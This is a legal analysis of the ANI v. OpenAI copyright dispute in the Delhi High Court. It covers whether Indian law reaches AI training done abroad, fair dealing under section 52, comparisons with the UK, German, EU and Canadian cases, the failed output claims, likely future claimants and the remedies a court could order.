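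The ruling may also help news agencies, because the Third Circuit held that copyright protects headnotes even though they are short and stay close to the judges' own words. If a one-sentence summary of a ruling is original enough for copyright, a short wire report of an accident probably is too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the holding under the *merger* doctrine, which denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

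American judges also disagree about whether lost licence fees count as market harm. A publisher will say that unlicensed training deprives it of the fee OpenAI would otherwise have paid, and ANI told the Delhi court that OpenAI had bought licences from the Financial Times, the Associated Press and Condé Nast. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training. Chhabria thought the argument circular, since a developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair. The trial judge in the Ross case did count harm to a potential market for training data. Mills reads the appeal ruling as rejecting fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. On that reading, the ruling is broader than the case required, since Ross was a direct competitor.

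An Indian publisher might therefore want to sue in Delaware, where the Third Circuit's ruling binds trial judges and where OpenAI OpCo is registered. But the suit would probably be moved to New York. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent copyright suits against OpenAI from different parts of the country to one judge there, who follows the appeals court for that region.

ANI cited to Justice Bansal two decisions from the federal trial court in New York that favour news publishers. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), the court rejected a fair use defence from a service that sent customers extracts from news stories. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, it let publishers pursue a claim that an AI company's summaries could substitute for their articles. Both cases concern what a service delivers to its customers, so an Indian publisher would have a better chance in New York with evidence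 that ChatGPT's answers replace its reports than with a complaint about training alone.

### Could the Delhi court apply American law?

ANI might also ask the Delhi court to apply American copyright law to the copying that took place in the United States. Courts sometimes apply foreign copyright law. In *Lucasfilm v. Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that English courts could hear a claim that a man in England had infringed American copyright in the stormtrooper helmets from *Star Wars*.

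Suing in India under American law would be an awkward way to rescue the training claim. Section 62 of the Indian Act lets ANI sue at home, but it covers only suits "arising under this Chapter", meaning under the Indian statute. For a claim under American law, ANI would have to rely on section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure and prove American law through expert evidence. OpenAI could then plead American fair use instead of having to fit its conduct into section 52's list. ANI would save some legal costs but face most of the difficulties of an American suit.

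### What British and German courts decided

The British case that Professor Scaria cited in Delhi gives OpenAI less support than it seems to. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew its training claim during the trial because it accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK (Tobitt, 2025).

At a later hearing in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the English judge, Joanna Smith, had the order record that Getty's claims were "fought all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned". She wanted nobody, in the UK or elsewhere, to suggest later that the court had decided them. The withdrawal shows only that a well-funded claimant with experienced lawyers did not think it could win a British training claim unless the training took place in Britain.

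Getty tried to get round the problem with its remaining copyright claim. Under British law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that Getty argued that bringing the finished Stable Diffusion model into Britain was unlawful because training it there would have been infringement. On 4 November 2025, the judge accepted that an "article" could be intangible, but held that a model which does not store or reproduce the photographs is not an infringing copy of them.

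Getty has permission to appeal and argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no actual copy. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. Even if Getty wins, its argument would be hard to apply in India, because the Indian definition of an infringing copy refers to copies "made or imported in contravention of" the Act and includes no test of whether making the article in India would have infringed copyright.

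On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion about what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had returned nearly word for word in response to simple prompts. The court reasoned that texts that long and detailed could not have come back by chance, so the model must have memorised them. It held that the lyrics were still copies even though the model stored them as numerical values spread across its parameters. Germany's exception for *text and data mining* (automated analysis of large collections) lets a developer copy works to analyse them, but the court held that it does not cover a lasting copy inside the model. It found that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in the model and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers.

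GEMA could succeed without proving where OpenAI had made its training copies, because it complained about what the model contained and what users in Germany received. This helps ANI, but territory still matters. If the model is stored on an American server, so is any copy inside it, and the model's answers are then the strongest link to the country where the copyright owner sues.

ANI also needs better evidence, since Justice Bansal found no proof of memorisation. Memorisation is plausible, though. ANI told the court that OpenAI admits a model may repeat text verbatim when that text appears many times in its training data, and dozens of subscribers may publish the same ANI report. Tests on older, widely republished reports would be more informative than tests on the recent reports in ANI's complaint.

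### The EU, Canada and Japan

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs news portals in Hungary, alleges that Google trained Gemini models on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training, since nothing suggested that Google had trained on these articles. He discusses training outside the EU only in a hypothetical section on those questions, where he describes some of his views as provisional. The judges could therefore decide the case without ruling on overseas training.

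The rest of the opinion favours publishers on chatbot answers and developers on training. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented it as bad news for Google. Szpunar sees no territorial obstacle to applying the EU's right for press publishers to a chatbot that fetches their articles. A press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), explains that an answer may infringe if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Merely relating the facts does not infringe. Szpunar thinks the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training. The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to give judgment.

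Canadian law may be the most helpful to ANI. In *SOCAN v. Canadian Association of Internet Providers*, a 2004 case about music on the internet, Canada's Supreme Court held that Canadian copyright law can cover a transmission with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, and that the server's location is one factor among several. This resembles Justice Bansal's refusal to look only at the last step, but the Canadian case concerned communicating music to the public, where sending the work is itself the regulated act, while ANI's complaint is about reproduction. In November 2025 an Ontario judge let a suit by Canadian news publishers against OpenAI go ahead despite the company's objections to jurisdiction. That ruling was mainly about whether the Ontario court could hear the case, so it does not settle how far Canadian copyright law extends to training abroad.

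Japan is a poor place to bring a training claim even against a developer that trains there. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act permits the use of works for data analysis unless it would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025 over its retrieval and reuse of their articles.

| Case | Whom it helps on territorial reach | Limits on its use in India |
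|---|---|---|
| *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross* (US) | Neither side | They apply American fair use to American conduct |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK) | OpenAI, slightly | The court never decided the training claim, and British import law differs |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | ANI, if it can prove memorisation | The ruling turned on copies in the model and its answers |
| *Like Company v. Google* (EU) | ANI on answers; neither side yet on training | The opinion is advisory, and India has no equivalent text-mining exception |
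| *SOCAN* (Canada) | ANI, by analogy | It concerned transmission to the public, not reproduction |

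## If Indian law applies, is AI training still protected as fair dealing?

OpenAI could still avoid liability if the Indian Copyright Act applies to training done overseas. Justice Bansal applied Indian law in July and provisionally found that section 52(1)(a)(i) permits the training, so ANI has to defeat that defence as well as preserve the finding that the Act applies. It has good arguments about the meaning of "private" use and about the licences that OpenAI buys from other publishers. Its argument that a commercial company cannot use the defence is weaker. ANI lost its output claim mainly on the evidence, so a publisher with better examples might succeed.

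### Storing a report is copying it

The judge's reasoning initially favored ANI. OpenAI admitted that it stores ANI's reports at least temporarily during training, but argued that this is only an intermediate step, that no person reads the stored text, and that training extracts grammar and language patterns rather than ANI's way of telling a story. Professor Scaria, one of the court's two advisers, added that the Act gives owners no separate right over storage, so storage infringes only as part of a reproduction.

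Justice Bansal accepted neither argument because he counted even temporary electronic storage as reproduction. OpenAI therefore needed a defence. The Canadian copyright scholar Geist (2026) explains that the case then depended on whether the copying qualified as fair dealing.

This part of the ruling helps other rights holders too. Storing the text infringes copyright unless section 52 covers the use, even if the developer deletes the text after training or shows that its model learned only patterns.

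ANI did not identify any particular report that OpenAI had used in training, and Justice Bansal of the Delhi High Court wrote that its plaint had no factual basis for finding infringement on the training claim. He considered fair dealing only because OpenAI had admitted the storage.

### Is training a "private" use?

Section 52(1)(a) permits fair dealing with any work, except a computer program, for "private or personal use, including research", for criticism or review, and for reporting current events. OpenAI relied on private use and research. It had to show first that its purpose was on this list (the *purpose test*) and then that its dealing was fair (the *fairness test*).

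In its appeal, ANI argues that the judge widened the closed list of fair dealing purposes beyond what Parliament wrote by including commercial exploitation at scale (Srivastava, 2026, *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*).

Justice Bansal did not add a purpose to the list, so the disagreement is about how broadly to read the purposes already listed. He treated section 52 as a set of users' rights that courts should interpret broadly, relying partly on *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), in which Canada's Supreme Court took that view of Canadian fair dealing.

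Indian authority for the broad approach is mixed. In *Oxford v. Narendera Publishing* (2008), a dispute over guidebooks to school textbooks, a single Delhi judge called for a liberal reading. The Division Bench upheld the result on appeal in 2011, under the name *B.D. Bhandari*, but wrote that "all the cases of fair dealing are infringements", which makes fair dealing sound more like an excuse for infringement than a right. In a later case about photocopied course packs, another Division Bench noted that counsel for both sides agreed that section 52 is not an exception, but an agreement between lawyers is weaker authority than a ruling on a contested point.

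#### Commercial use

The wording of the Act is against ANI on commercial use. Section 52(1)(a) does not exclude commercial use, while several other parts of section 52 expressly do, including those on "non-commercial personal use" of computer programs and on non-commercial public libraries. Justice Bansal also pointed out that, under the other purposes in section 52(1)(a), a paid critic may quote from a book and a news agency may report current events for profit.

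ANI cited two cases in which courts refused this defence to businesses. In *Rupendra Kashyap v. Jiwan Publishing House* (1996), publishers reprinted old school examination papers. In *Tips Industries v. Wynk Music* (2019), a streaming service supplied songs to its customers. Both businesses tried to rely on their customers' private use or study. OpenAI instead relies on its own use and, in the judge's view, does not pass ANI's reports to anyone.

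His conclusion that companies may use the defence is persuasive, but the comparison with critics and journalists supports it less than it seems to, because the Act does not require their use to be private. *CCH* has a similar weakness. The Canadian court held that lawyers working for paying clients were doing "research", but Canada's statute lists research and private study as separate purposes. India's Act also said "research or private study" until 1994, when Parliament changed the wording to "private use, including research", which suggests that research now has to be private too.

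OpenAI can answer that Parliament was widening the exception in 1994. According to the notes on that bill, an unduly narrow reading of "private study" might lead to "harassment to public". This concern explains why Parliament wanted to protect ordinary readers, but it has little bearing on a company copying much of the web.

#### Private, personal and research

ANI argued that only a human being can make private use of a work. Justice Bansal noted that dictionaries also apply "private" to groups and companies, and reasoned that the word would be redundant if it meant the same as "personal". He found the use "purely private" because only OpenAI's models can access the stored reports.

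The redundancy argument also works against him. The Act already said "private use" when Parliament added "personal" in 2012. If "private" covered whatever an individual or a company does out of public view, "personal" seems to have added nothing.

Adarsh Ramanujan, the court's other adviser, made the more basic objection that even if the training process is private, the use is not, because the public receives its results. Suppose a caterer photocopies a cookbook and uses the copy to cook for paying customers, who never see it. Justice Bansal's test is based on who can see the copy. Ramanujan's is based on what the copy is for, which seems closer to the statute because the exception depends on the purpose of the dealing.

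The judge also relied on *Academy of General Education, Manipal v. B. Malini Mallya* (2009), a Supreme Court case about an institute that had performed a ballet without the copyright owner's permission. He read it as holding that a dance performance at an educational institution was private use. But in the passage he quoted, the Court said only that an injunction would not apply "if some performance or dance" came within the exception, not that one did.

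On research, Justice Bansal reasoned that studying material is usually a closed, intermediate step before someone publishes a book, writes a judgment or develops a drug. He said training resembles this because the software analyses text and corrects its own errors before anyone uses the finished model. He acknowledged that Parliament could not have imagined language models in 2012, but he applied *updating construction*, the principle that courts read old statutes in light of new technology. The Supreme Court had used it to admit expert evidence about typewriting under the Evidence Act of 1872. He added that a robot teacher should be able to rely on the exception for teachers.

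Updating construction deals with the objection that a machine does the reading, but it does not settle where research ends and product development begins. Many companies analyse data to improve what they sell, and if all such analysis counts as research, the word excludes very little. ANI understated what training involves when it argued that OpenAI merely copies its expression and generates answers from it, but its argument does identify this problem.

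Before the ruling, Scaria had defended a broad reading, arguing that copyright exists to promote the creation and spread of new works and that a model's learning gives outsiders no access to the originals. Bhalla and Singhal's *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, written after the ruling, calls the judgment a likely "foundational stepping stone" for Indian disputes over training. The two advisers' disagreement shows how much of the judgment the Division Bench could still overturn.

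### Was OpenAI's use fair?

The Act does not define fair dealing, and Justice Bansal found that Indian courts had used several different tests. He set three questions for this case:

1. Did OpenAI use ANI's reports only for training?
2. Would the use compete with ANI or damage its legitimate interests?
3. Does ChatGPT serve the public interest?

He answered all three in OpenAI's favour. ANI had given no instance of OpenAI using its reports for anything but training. ANI gathers news and earns money from subscribers, licences and advertising, whereas people use ChatGPT for many purposes besides news, such as translation, study and writing. He found that when they do ask it for news, it gives summaries or snippets that cite the source. ANI had offered only "bare averments", or assertions without evidence, that it had lost market share or subscription revenue. On the public interest, he cited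 the benefits of language models for education, scientific research and people with disabilities.

Justice Bansal's test leaves out how much OpenAI copied. Two Indian decisions that he discusses, *Blackwood v. A.N. Parasuraman* (1958) and *ESPN Star Sports v. Global Broadcast News* (2008), treat the amount taken as relevant. ANI's objection to copying at scale would be relevant to that question, since the defence has no express size limit but a court can ask whether copying whole reports was fair. OpenAI could cite *Narendera Publishing* in reply. In a passage that Justice Bansal quoted, the judge in that case thought that copying a whole work might not matter if the new use had a substantially different purpose.

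He also counted ANI's lack of financial evidence against it, although a passage he quotes from *CCH* requires the defendant to prove that its dealing was fair. ANI had to show a credible case to get an interim injunction, so its failure to produce figures hurt its case at that stage. At trial, OpenAI should have to do more than point to gaps in ANI's evidence.

#### OpenAI's licences with other publishers

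ANI's most promising argument on fairness is that a market for training licences exists and that a court should weigh this when assessing fairness. According to Srivastava, ANI says that OpenAI's licences with publishers such as the Financial Times cover training as well as distribution, and asks why OpenAI would need them if training were fair dealing anyway.

The July judgment includes the licences among ANI's arguments but not in its fairness analysis, which covers whether ChatGPT's answers replace ANI's reports and whether ANI has lost business. A publisher can keep every subscriber and still lose a fee that a developer would otherwise have paid. Justice Bansal came closest to this point when he refused the injunction, writing that a developer could not afford to build a language model if it needed licences from many sources. That may be true, but it does not address the loss to publishers.

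The licences do not prove ANI's case on their own. A developer may pay for archive access, a live news feed or permission to display passages, as well as for training, and it may also pay to avoid a lawsuit. The contracts would show how much of the price, if any, relates to training. American judges disagree about whether to count such lost fees, and the Division Bench would have to decide the question under Indian law.

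#### Foreign cases and the public interest

The judgment's use of American cases is another weak point. Justice Bansal notes that the Division Bench in the course-pack case found American decisions applying the four-factor test unpersuasive in India. He then relies on three such decisions, *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Authors Guild v. Google*, to support his view that OpenAI's purpose was different and its product was not a substitute. *B.D. Bhandari* partly supports this approach, because the bench in that case borrowed the American idea of transformative use. But he quotes *Kadrey* on the usefulness of language models without mentioning the court's warning that they can flood the market with competing text.

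The public-interest question, whether ChatGPT benefits the public, is so broad that the answer would be yes for almost any popular product. A narrower question would be whether the public benefits from OpenAI copying ANI's reports without paying for them. OpenAI described those reports as a minuscule part of its training data, and ANI now uses that statement to argue that an injunction would do little harm to AI development. By the same logic, the benefits of ChatGPT as a whole do little to show whether copying one agency's reports is fair.

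### Why the output claim failed

To win its claim over ChatGPT's outputs, ANI had to show that the chatbot had reproduced its wording. Copyright does not protect facts, so a chatbot may tell a user what happened as long as it does not copy the reporter's way of telling it. Justice Bansal also required closer similarity for news than for songs, because a lyricist has more creative freedom than a reporter. Such claims are difficult to win almost everywhere, and Geist observes that courts have generally dismissed them, with a few exceptions, because copyright owners struggle to prove reproduction.

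ANI claimed that ChatGPT had memorised its reports, but all the examples it gave appeared after the models' training data ended. One was a September 2024 interview with the politician Omar Abdullah about an aircraft hijacking. The judge inferred that ChatGPT had instead retrieved these reports from ANI's website.

#### The interview with Neeraj Chopra's mother

The remaining question was whether ChatGPT's answers were too similar to ANI's reports. In court, ANI concentrated on an interview with the mother of Neeraj Chopra, an Indian javelin thrower who won silver at the 2024 Olympics. ANI first asked ChatGPT what she had told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist, and received a summary in different words. It then typed, "Please try to tell me exactly what she said". ChatGPT gave part of a quotation that ANI had published, along with its own commentary.

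Justice Bansal found no substantial copying. He reasoned that Chopra's mother owned the quoted words and the right to translate them, and that ANI's full article was much longer than the part ANI had compared. He also called the second request an *adversarial prompt*, one designed to manipulate a model's output.

Several of these reasons are open to challenge:

- **The translation.** The interview was in Hindi and ANI had translated it, so any English wording that ChatGPT copied may have been ANI's. Copyright ordinarily protects a translation separately from the original.
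- **The prompt.** "Exactly" is a word that an ordinary reader might use when asking for a quotation.
- **The comparison.** Section 14 protects "any substantial part" of a work, but the judge compared the works as wholes. In *Star India v. Leo Burnett*, the Bombay High Court decision he cited for this method, the court expressly did not consider whether copying a single striking scene could be substantial.

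Even so, one partial quotation was weak evidence of copying, and ANI's other examples added little. When ANI asked ChatGPT for the latest updates from its website, ChatGPT listed four stories but paraphrased them. The headline "Indian indices opened in green after ease in US inflation" became a sentence about Indian stock markets and a global rally. OpenAI gave the court a note disputing every example in the plaint, and ANI did not rebut it.

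#### Retrieval remains largely untested

Justice Bansal noted that ANI had not pleaded that retrieval itself infringes copyright, and Ramanujan had urged him to leave the question for trial. The judgment still ends with a provisional finding that ChatGPT's retrieved answers do not infringe. A later court could reasonably treat this as a finding about ANI's examples rather than a general approval of retrieval.

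### What could a later claimant do differently?

The foreign cases that Justice Bansal distinguished illustrate the kind of evidence he found missing. In the American suit against Cohere, publishers listed 75 instances of copying and alleged that 50 were verbatim. In *Meltwater*, the court found verbatim copying from 33 articles.

| What another claimant might prove | What ANI showed | Why it could change the result |
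|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts produce verbatim text from works that predate the training cut-off | One partial quotation, from a report published after the cut-off | It would support memorisation and cast doubt on the finding that the use stays private |
| Particular works were in the training data | No specific works | It would supply the factual foundation that the judge found missing |
| ChatGPT cost the claimant sales, readers or licence fees | No financial evidence | It would weaken the finding that the use caused no damage |
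| The developer copied novels, songs or textbooks | Short news reports | These works usually contain more creative expression, and a chatbot may compete directly with a textbook |
| People outside the company could access the stored works | No evidence of outside access | The finding of private use depends on the data staying inside the company |

Scaria cited research on image memorisation in which attempts to extract training data succeeded for about 0.03% of the sample, mostly images that appeared more than 100 times. Those figures do not apply directly to text, but they are another reason to test widely republished works first.

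Record labels and film studios would still face the fair dealing defence. In 2012 Parliament extended it from literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works to "any work", which includes recordings and films. Any claimant would also need to prove ownership. Justice Bansal provisionally accepted a sample contract between ANI and its contributors, but left OpenAI free to dispute ownership of individual works at trial.

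#### Pirated and paywalled works

ANI did not allege that OpenAI had bypassed a paywall or taken ANI's reports from an unauthorised source. A book publisher, however, might be able to show that a developer had used a pirate library. Justice Bansal noted that *Bartz* treated pirated books differently from lawfully acquired ones, but his own reading of the Indian Act makes that distinction harder to rely on.

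In 2012, Parliament added an explanation to section 52(1)(a) that permits electronic storage for the listed purposes, including the incidental storage of a computer program "which is not itself an infringing copy". ANI argued that the source copy must be lawful for every type of work. Justice Bansal read the commas as limiting this condition to computer programs. On his reading, a developer who trains on a pirated novel does not automatically lose the defence.

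He feared that ANI's reading would let a researcher photocopy a page from a library book but not scan it. This example concerns the format of the new copy and assumes the library obtained its book lawfully, so it gives little reason to protect someone who copies a pirated book. A publisher could accept his reading of the explanation and still argue that taking books from a pirate site, or bypassing a paywall, is not *fair* dealing. His three questions do not mention where the copy came from, but he devised them for the facts of ANI's case.

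Because ANI's reports were free to read, the source of OpenAI's copies did little to help ANI's case. Jha reports that ANI has a ground of appeal about public availability, but it does not address Justice Bansal's reasoning. He accepted that free reports remain in copyright but found that section 52 permits OpenAI's copying.

#### A claim about retrieval copies

A later publisher could also plead a claim that ANI left out, over the copy a developer may store, at least briefly, when its chatbot fetches a web page to answer a question. Under Justice Bansal's broad view of storage, that copy would be a reproduction. His finding of fairness would not settle whether the copy was lawful, because he found that OpenAI stored ANI's reports only for training, and this copy serves a different purpose.

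The developer might rely on section 52(1)(c), which permits some transient or incidental storage to provide links or access, unless the owner has expressly prohibited it. The publisher would also have to show that the copying took place in India, or persuade the court that the July reasoning about a chain of events should extend to retrieval.

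## Who could sue which AI developers in India, and what could a court order?

Any copyright owner based in India can sue a foreign AI developer in the owner's home court, as ANI did. But if OpenAI wins its challenge, Indian law would support a claim over training only against a developer that copied the works in India. A court is more likely to award a successful claimant money than to order the developer to change or withdraw a trained model, and the claimant may have to collect that money in America.

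### The possible claimants

The most likely next claimants are members of the three trade bodies that supported ANI: the Federation of Indian Publishers, the Indian Music Industry and the Digital News Publishers Association (DNPA), which represents the digital arms of outlets such as The Indian Express and Hindustan Times. None of these bodies is a plaintiff, so a member that wants damages has to sue in its own name and prove it owns the works.

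Proving ownership can take a lot of paperwork. OpenAI denied that ANI owned the reports on its website. According to CMS (2026), ANI responded with employment and service contracts, affidavits from the authors, and documents showing that its chief editor, an employee, had conducted the interviews.

Newspapers would find it harder to prove that they own the rights, because the Act gives them only limited rights in their employees' articles unless a contract provides otherwise. A byline may not help, because under section 55(2) a court presumes that the person named as author on a published work is its author, and the newspaper must then prove how it acquired the rights. Unsigned reports are easier, because section 54, in the Copyright Office of India's *Chapter XII Civil Remedies*, treats the publisher of an anonymous work as its owner until someone establishes who wrote it. A newspaper would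 also have to exclude from its claim any reports that it took from agencies such as ANI.

Under section 19, a freelancer's assignment of copyright to a newspaper lasts five years and covers only India unless it states otherwise. If OpenAI won and the newspaper had to sue in America, it might have no rights in the freelancer's articles to enforce there.

Book publishers usually get their rights from authors. An exclusive licensee can sue, but section 61 normally requires it to make the copyright owner a defendant, and the owner may dispute the claim. Older contracts may not cover AI. Since 2012, under section 18, an assignment has covered a mode of exploitation that was not in commercial use when the assignment was made only if the assignment specifically mentions that mode. An author could argue that AI training is such a mode. The publisher would reply that training involves ordinary reproduction,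 and that it already holds the reproduction right.

Record labels have the clearest title, at least to recordings, because the Act treats the producer of a recording as its author. Section 52A also requires published recordings to display the copyright owner's name (India Code). But a text chatbot is trained on lyrics, which have a separate copyright that a label may not own, so the recordings matter more in a suit against a developer of music generators.

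All three groups would also need evidence that a developer copied their works. News publishers can search the public index of Common Crawl, a large web archive, for pages from their own sites. The Atlantic has published tools for searching Books3 and LibGen, two pirated book collections that some developers used. Record labels that sued the music generators Suno and Udio in the United States pointed to outputs that closely resembled known songs.

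A match in an archive does not show that a particular developer used that archive. The claimant would probably need a court order requiring the developer to disclose its records. The claimant could also cite section 109 of India's evidence statute, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, which requires a party to prove facts that are especially within its own knowledge. Courts do not usually let that rule replace a claimant's initial evidence, so a publisher should identify some older works before it sues.

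### The developers they could sue

A developer's exposure depends on where it copied the works and what it offers in India.

| Developer | Where it trains | What it offers in India | Main claim if OpenAI wins on overseas training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | ChatGPT | Outputs |
| Google | Several data centres, which it has not fully listed | Gemini and AI answers in Search | Outputs, plus any training in India |
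| Meta | Mainly the United States | Meta AI, including in WhatsApp | Outputs |
| Anthropic | Mainly the United States | Claude | Outputs |
| Perplexity | Abroad, partly by adapting other companies' models | An AI search service | Retrieval and outputs |
| Open-weight developer with no Indian business | Abroad | A model that anyone can download | Possibly a claim against an Indian company that hosts the model |
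| Sarvam | India | Models for Indian languages | Training and outputs |

Perplexity is a natural target for news publishers because it builds answers from live web pages. A publisher suing it could focus on retrieval, which ANI did not plead as a separate infringement.

Google and OpenAI could become easier to sue as they expand in India. Google is building a large data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would take data-centre capacity from the Tata group. Running a finished model there is not training, but the model's presence on an Indian server could matter if an Indian court agreed with the Munich court that a model can contain copies of the works it memorised. Those copies would then be in India. The publisher would still have to prove that the model had memorised its works.

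An *open-weight* developer publishes its model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that others can download and run it. An Indian publisher could sue such a developer in the publisher's home court under section 62, even if the developer had no office or customers in India. The judgment might have no practical effect if the developer ignored it. An Indian company that hosts the model would be a more practical defendant, although it did not make the training copies. It would be liable for its own copy of the model only if that copy contained a substantial part of the publisher's works.

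### Indian developers and their foreign competitors

Suppose Sarvam and OpenAI each save the same ANI report for training, Sarvam in Bengaluru and OpenAI in Texas, and both offer a chatbot in Delhi. If OpenAI wins on territorial reach, Indian copyright law would apply only to Sarvam's copy. Sarvam would still owe nothing while Justice Bansal's view of fair dealing stands, since that defence would protect it too. If ANI got that view overturned, Sarvam could owe damages for copying the report, while OpenAI, its larger competitor, would not be liable under the Indian Act for making the same copy in Texas.

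An Indian company could escape this liability by training abroad, or reduce it by starting with a foreign open-weight model and only adjusting it in India. Either choice would undermine the government's programme to develop models domestically. Sarvam, which the Delhi High Court named as an example of India's progress, received subsidised computing power in India under that programme and could lose the subsidy if it moved its training abroad.

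Indian developers therefore share OpenAI's interest in fair dealing but not in limiting the Act's reach. The judgment records no argument about jurisdiction from the start-up Flux Labs or the two think tanks on OpenAI's side.

This imbalance gives ANI a good policy argument but does not change the wording of the Act. Developers already face different copyright laws depending on where they train their models. Japan's exception, for example, is broader than Germany's. OpenAI would also remain subject to American law. Parliament could remove India's disadvantage by extending the Act to overseas training or by giving domestic developers an express exception.

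### Why the judge refused an interim injunction

ANI asked Justice Bansal to stop OpenAI from using ANI's works and to order the company to delete those "held and stored in whatever form". ANI argued that ChatGPT diverted readers from its website, reduced its advertising income and hurt its ability to sell AI summaries of its own reports.

OpenAI answered that deletion would give ANI its final remedy before trial and would conflict with a duty under American law to preserve training data. Broadband India Forum, a think tank supporting OpenAI, added that ANI did not need an interim order because it had claimed damages.

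Justice Bansal refused an injunction mainly because ANI had shown no lost business and could be compensated with money later, whereas granting one might do lasting harm to OpenAI, Indian developers and ChatGPT's Indian users, many of whom use it for free. Bar and Bench's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* notes that the ruling does not establish that AI training never requires a licence.

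The judge's finding that ANI could wait for compensation is persuasive. His account of the harm to OpenAI is less persuasive because the harm would depend on the order, and he did not consider the possible orders separately. OpenAI said it had already blocked ANI's website from its crawlers, so an order to keep blocking it would have done OpenAI little harm. Deleting stored reports would have been more difficult, and withdrawing every model trained on them would have affected millions of users.

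ANI complained that OpenAI could still copy ANI's reports from subscribers' websites. Justice Bansal replied that the subscribers could block OpenAI too, but this leaves ANI relying on other companies to protect its copyright. A narrow order covering copies of ANI's reports on those sites might have addressed the problem, although OpenAI would have needed a way to recognise the copies.

### What could a final injunction require?

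A publisher that wins at trial will not automatically get a permanent injunction. Under section 38 of the Specific Relief Act, 1963, the court can consider whether money would be an adequate remedy, so ANI's licence offer could count against ANI again.

| Order | What the developer would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop collecting the works | Block the publisher's site and filter new training data | Other sites may republish the works |
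| Delete the stored copies | Search its training collections and erase the works | American courts may require it to keep evidence |
| Prevent infringing answers | Check answers for close matches before users receive them | Filters can miss paraphrases or block lawful quotations |
| Remove the works' influence from the model | Adjust the model through *machine unlearning* | Nobody can easily verify that the influence has gone |
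| Stop using the model | Train a replacement without the works, or withdraw the model from India | The cost could far exceed the publisher's loss |

ANI told the court that once its reports entered a model through training, OpenAI could not remove them. This helps ANI argue that the harm continues, but it also makes a removal order harder to justify. If ANI is right, OpenAI could fully comply only by training a new model without those reports. Courts would probably hesitate to order that when one agency's reports make up a tiny part of the training data.

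Regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Those models were much narrower than ChatGPT, and the case concerned deception about privacy rather than copyright.

An order limited to ChatGPT's answers would be more realistic. In *Swami Ramdev v. Facebook* (2019), a Delhi judge ordered platforms to remove defamatory material worldwide if it was uploaded from India, but only to block access from India if it was uploaded abroad. A court could similarly order OpenAI to stop giving a publisher's text to users in India, without regulating its answers elsewhere.

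### Damages and profits

Claims Journal (2024) reported that ANI sought initial damages of 20 million rupees, then worth $236,910. That is about 3% of the $7.5 million licence fee it had asked for. ANI probably based the amount more on a court rule than on an estimate of its loss. The Delhi High Court generally hears civil suits at first instance only if they are worth more than 20 million rupees, and claimants often value their suits close to that threshold. Court fees also rise with the amount claimed.

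India has no equivalent of America's statutory damages, so ANI would have to support a larger claim with evidence. The applicable rule, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 20 in Delhi High Court Intellectual Property Rights Division Rules, 2022* (2022), requires a claimant to give a reasonable estimate of the amount and the facts behind it. Mondaq's *Emerging trends of award of damages in ip suits* includes the royalties or licence fees that the claimant might have earned among the six factors the court considers. The other five are the claimant's lost profits, the infringer's gains, how long the infringement lasted, how deliberate or careless it was, and whether the infringer tried to limit the damage.

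Lost licence fees are ANI's best measure of its loss because it has no evidence of lost subscribers. But the fee it proposed does not establish a market price, because OpenAI never accepted it. The offer also covered ANI's videos and photographs, whereas the July ruling concerned its written reports. Contracts between developers and comparable news agencies would be better evidence of a market price.

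Delhi judges have occasionally awarded much larger sums against foreign companies. In February 2025, one ordered an Amazon company to pay about $39 million for trademark infringement in *Lifestyle Equities v. Amazon Technologies*. A Division Bench stayed the award that July. The claimant had originally sought only about 20 million rupees, so ANI would be wise to amend its claim before trial if it wants much more.

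According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a claimant can choose between damages for actual loss and an *account of profits*, which makes the infringer hand over its profit from the infringement. An account of profits would be unattractive against an AI developer. The claimant would have to separate the profit its works generated from the profit generated by everything else in the model, and a developer that spends more than it earns may have no profit to hand over.

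Section 55 limits the money a court can award against an infringer that neither knew nor had reason to know that copyright existed in a work. OpenAI could hardly claim such ignorance about a professional news agency's work. A sincere belief that training was fair dealing would not be enough, because the test concerns knowledge of the copyright.

#### Claims outside copyright

ANI also accused OpenAI of unfair competition, and ThePrint discusses two further grounds, disparagement and unjust enrichment. CMS reports that ANI objected to ChatGPT inventing information and attributing it to the agency. ANI could still pursue that complaint if the court ruled against it on training done overseas, because people in India read the false attributions and ANI's reputation there could suffer.

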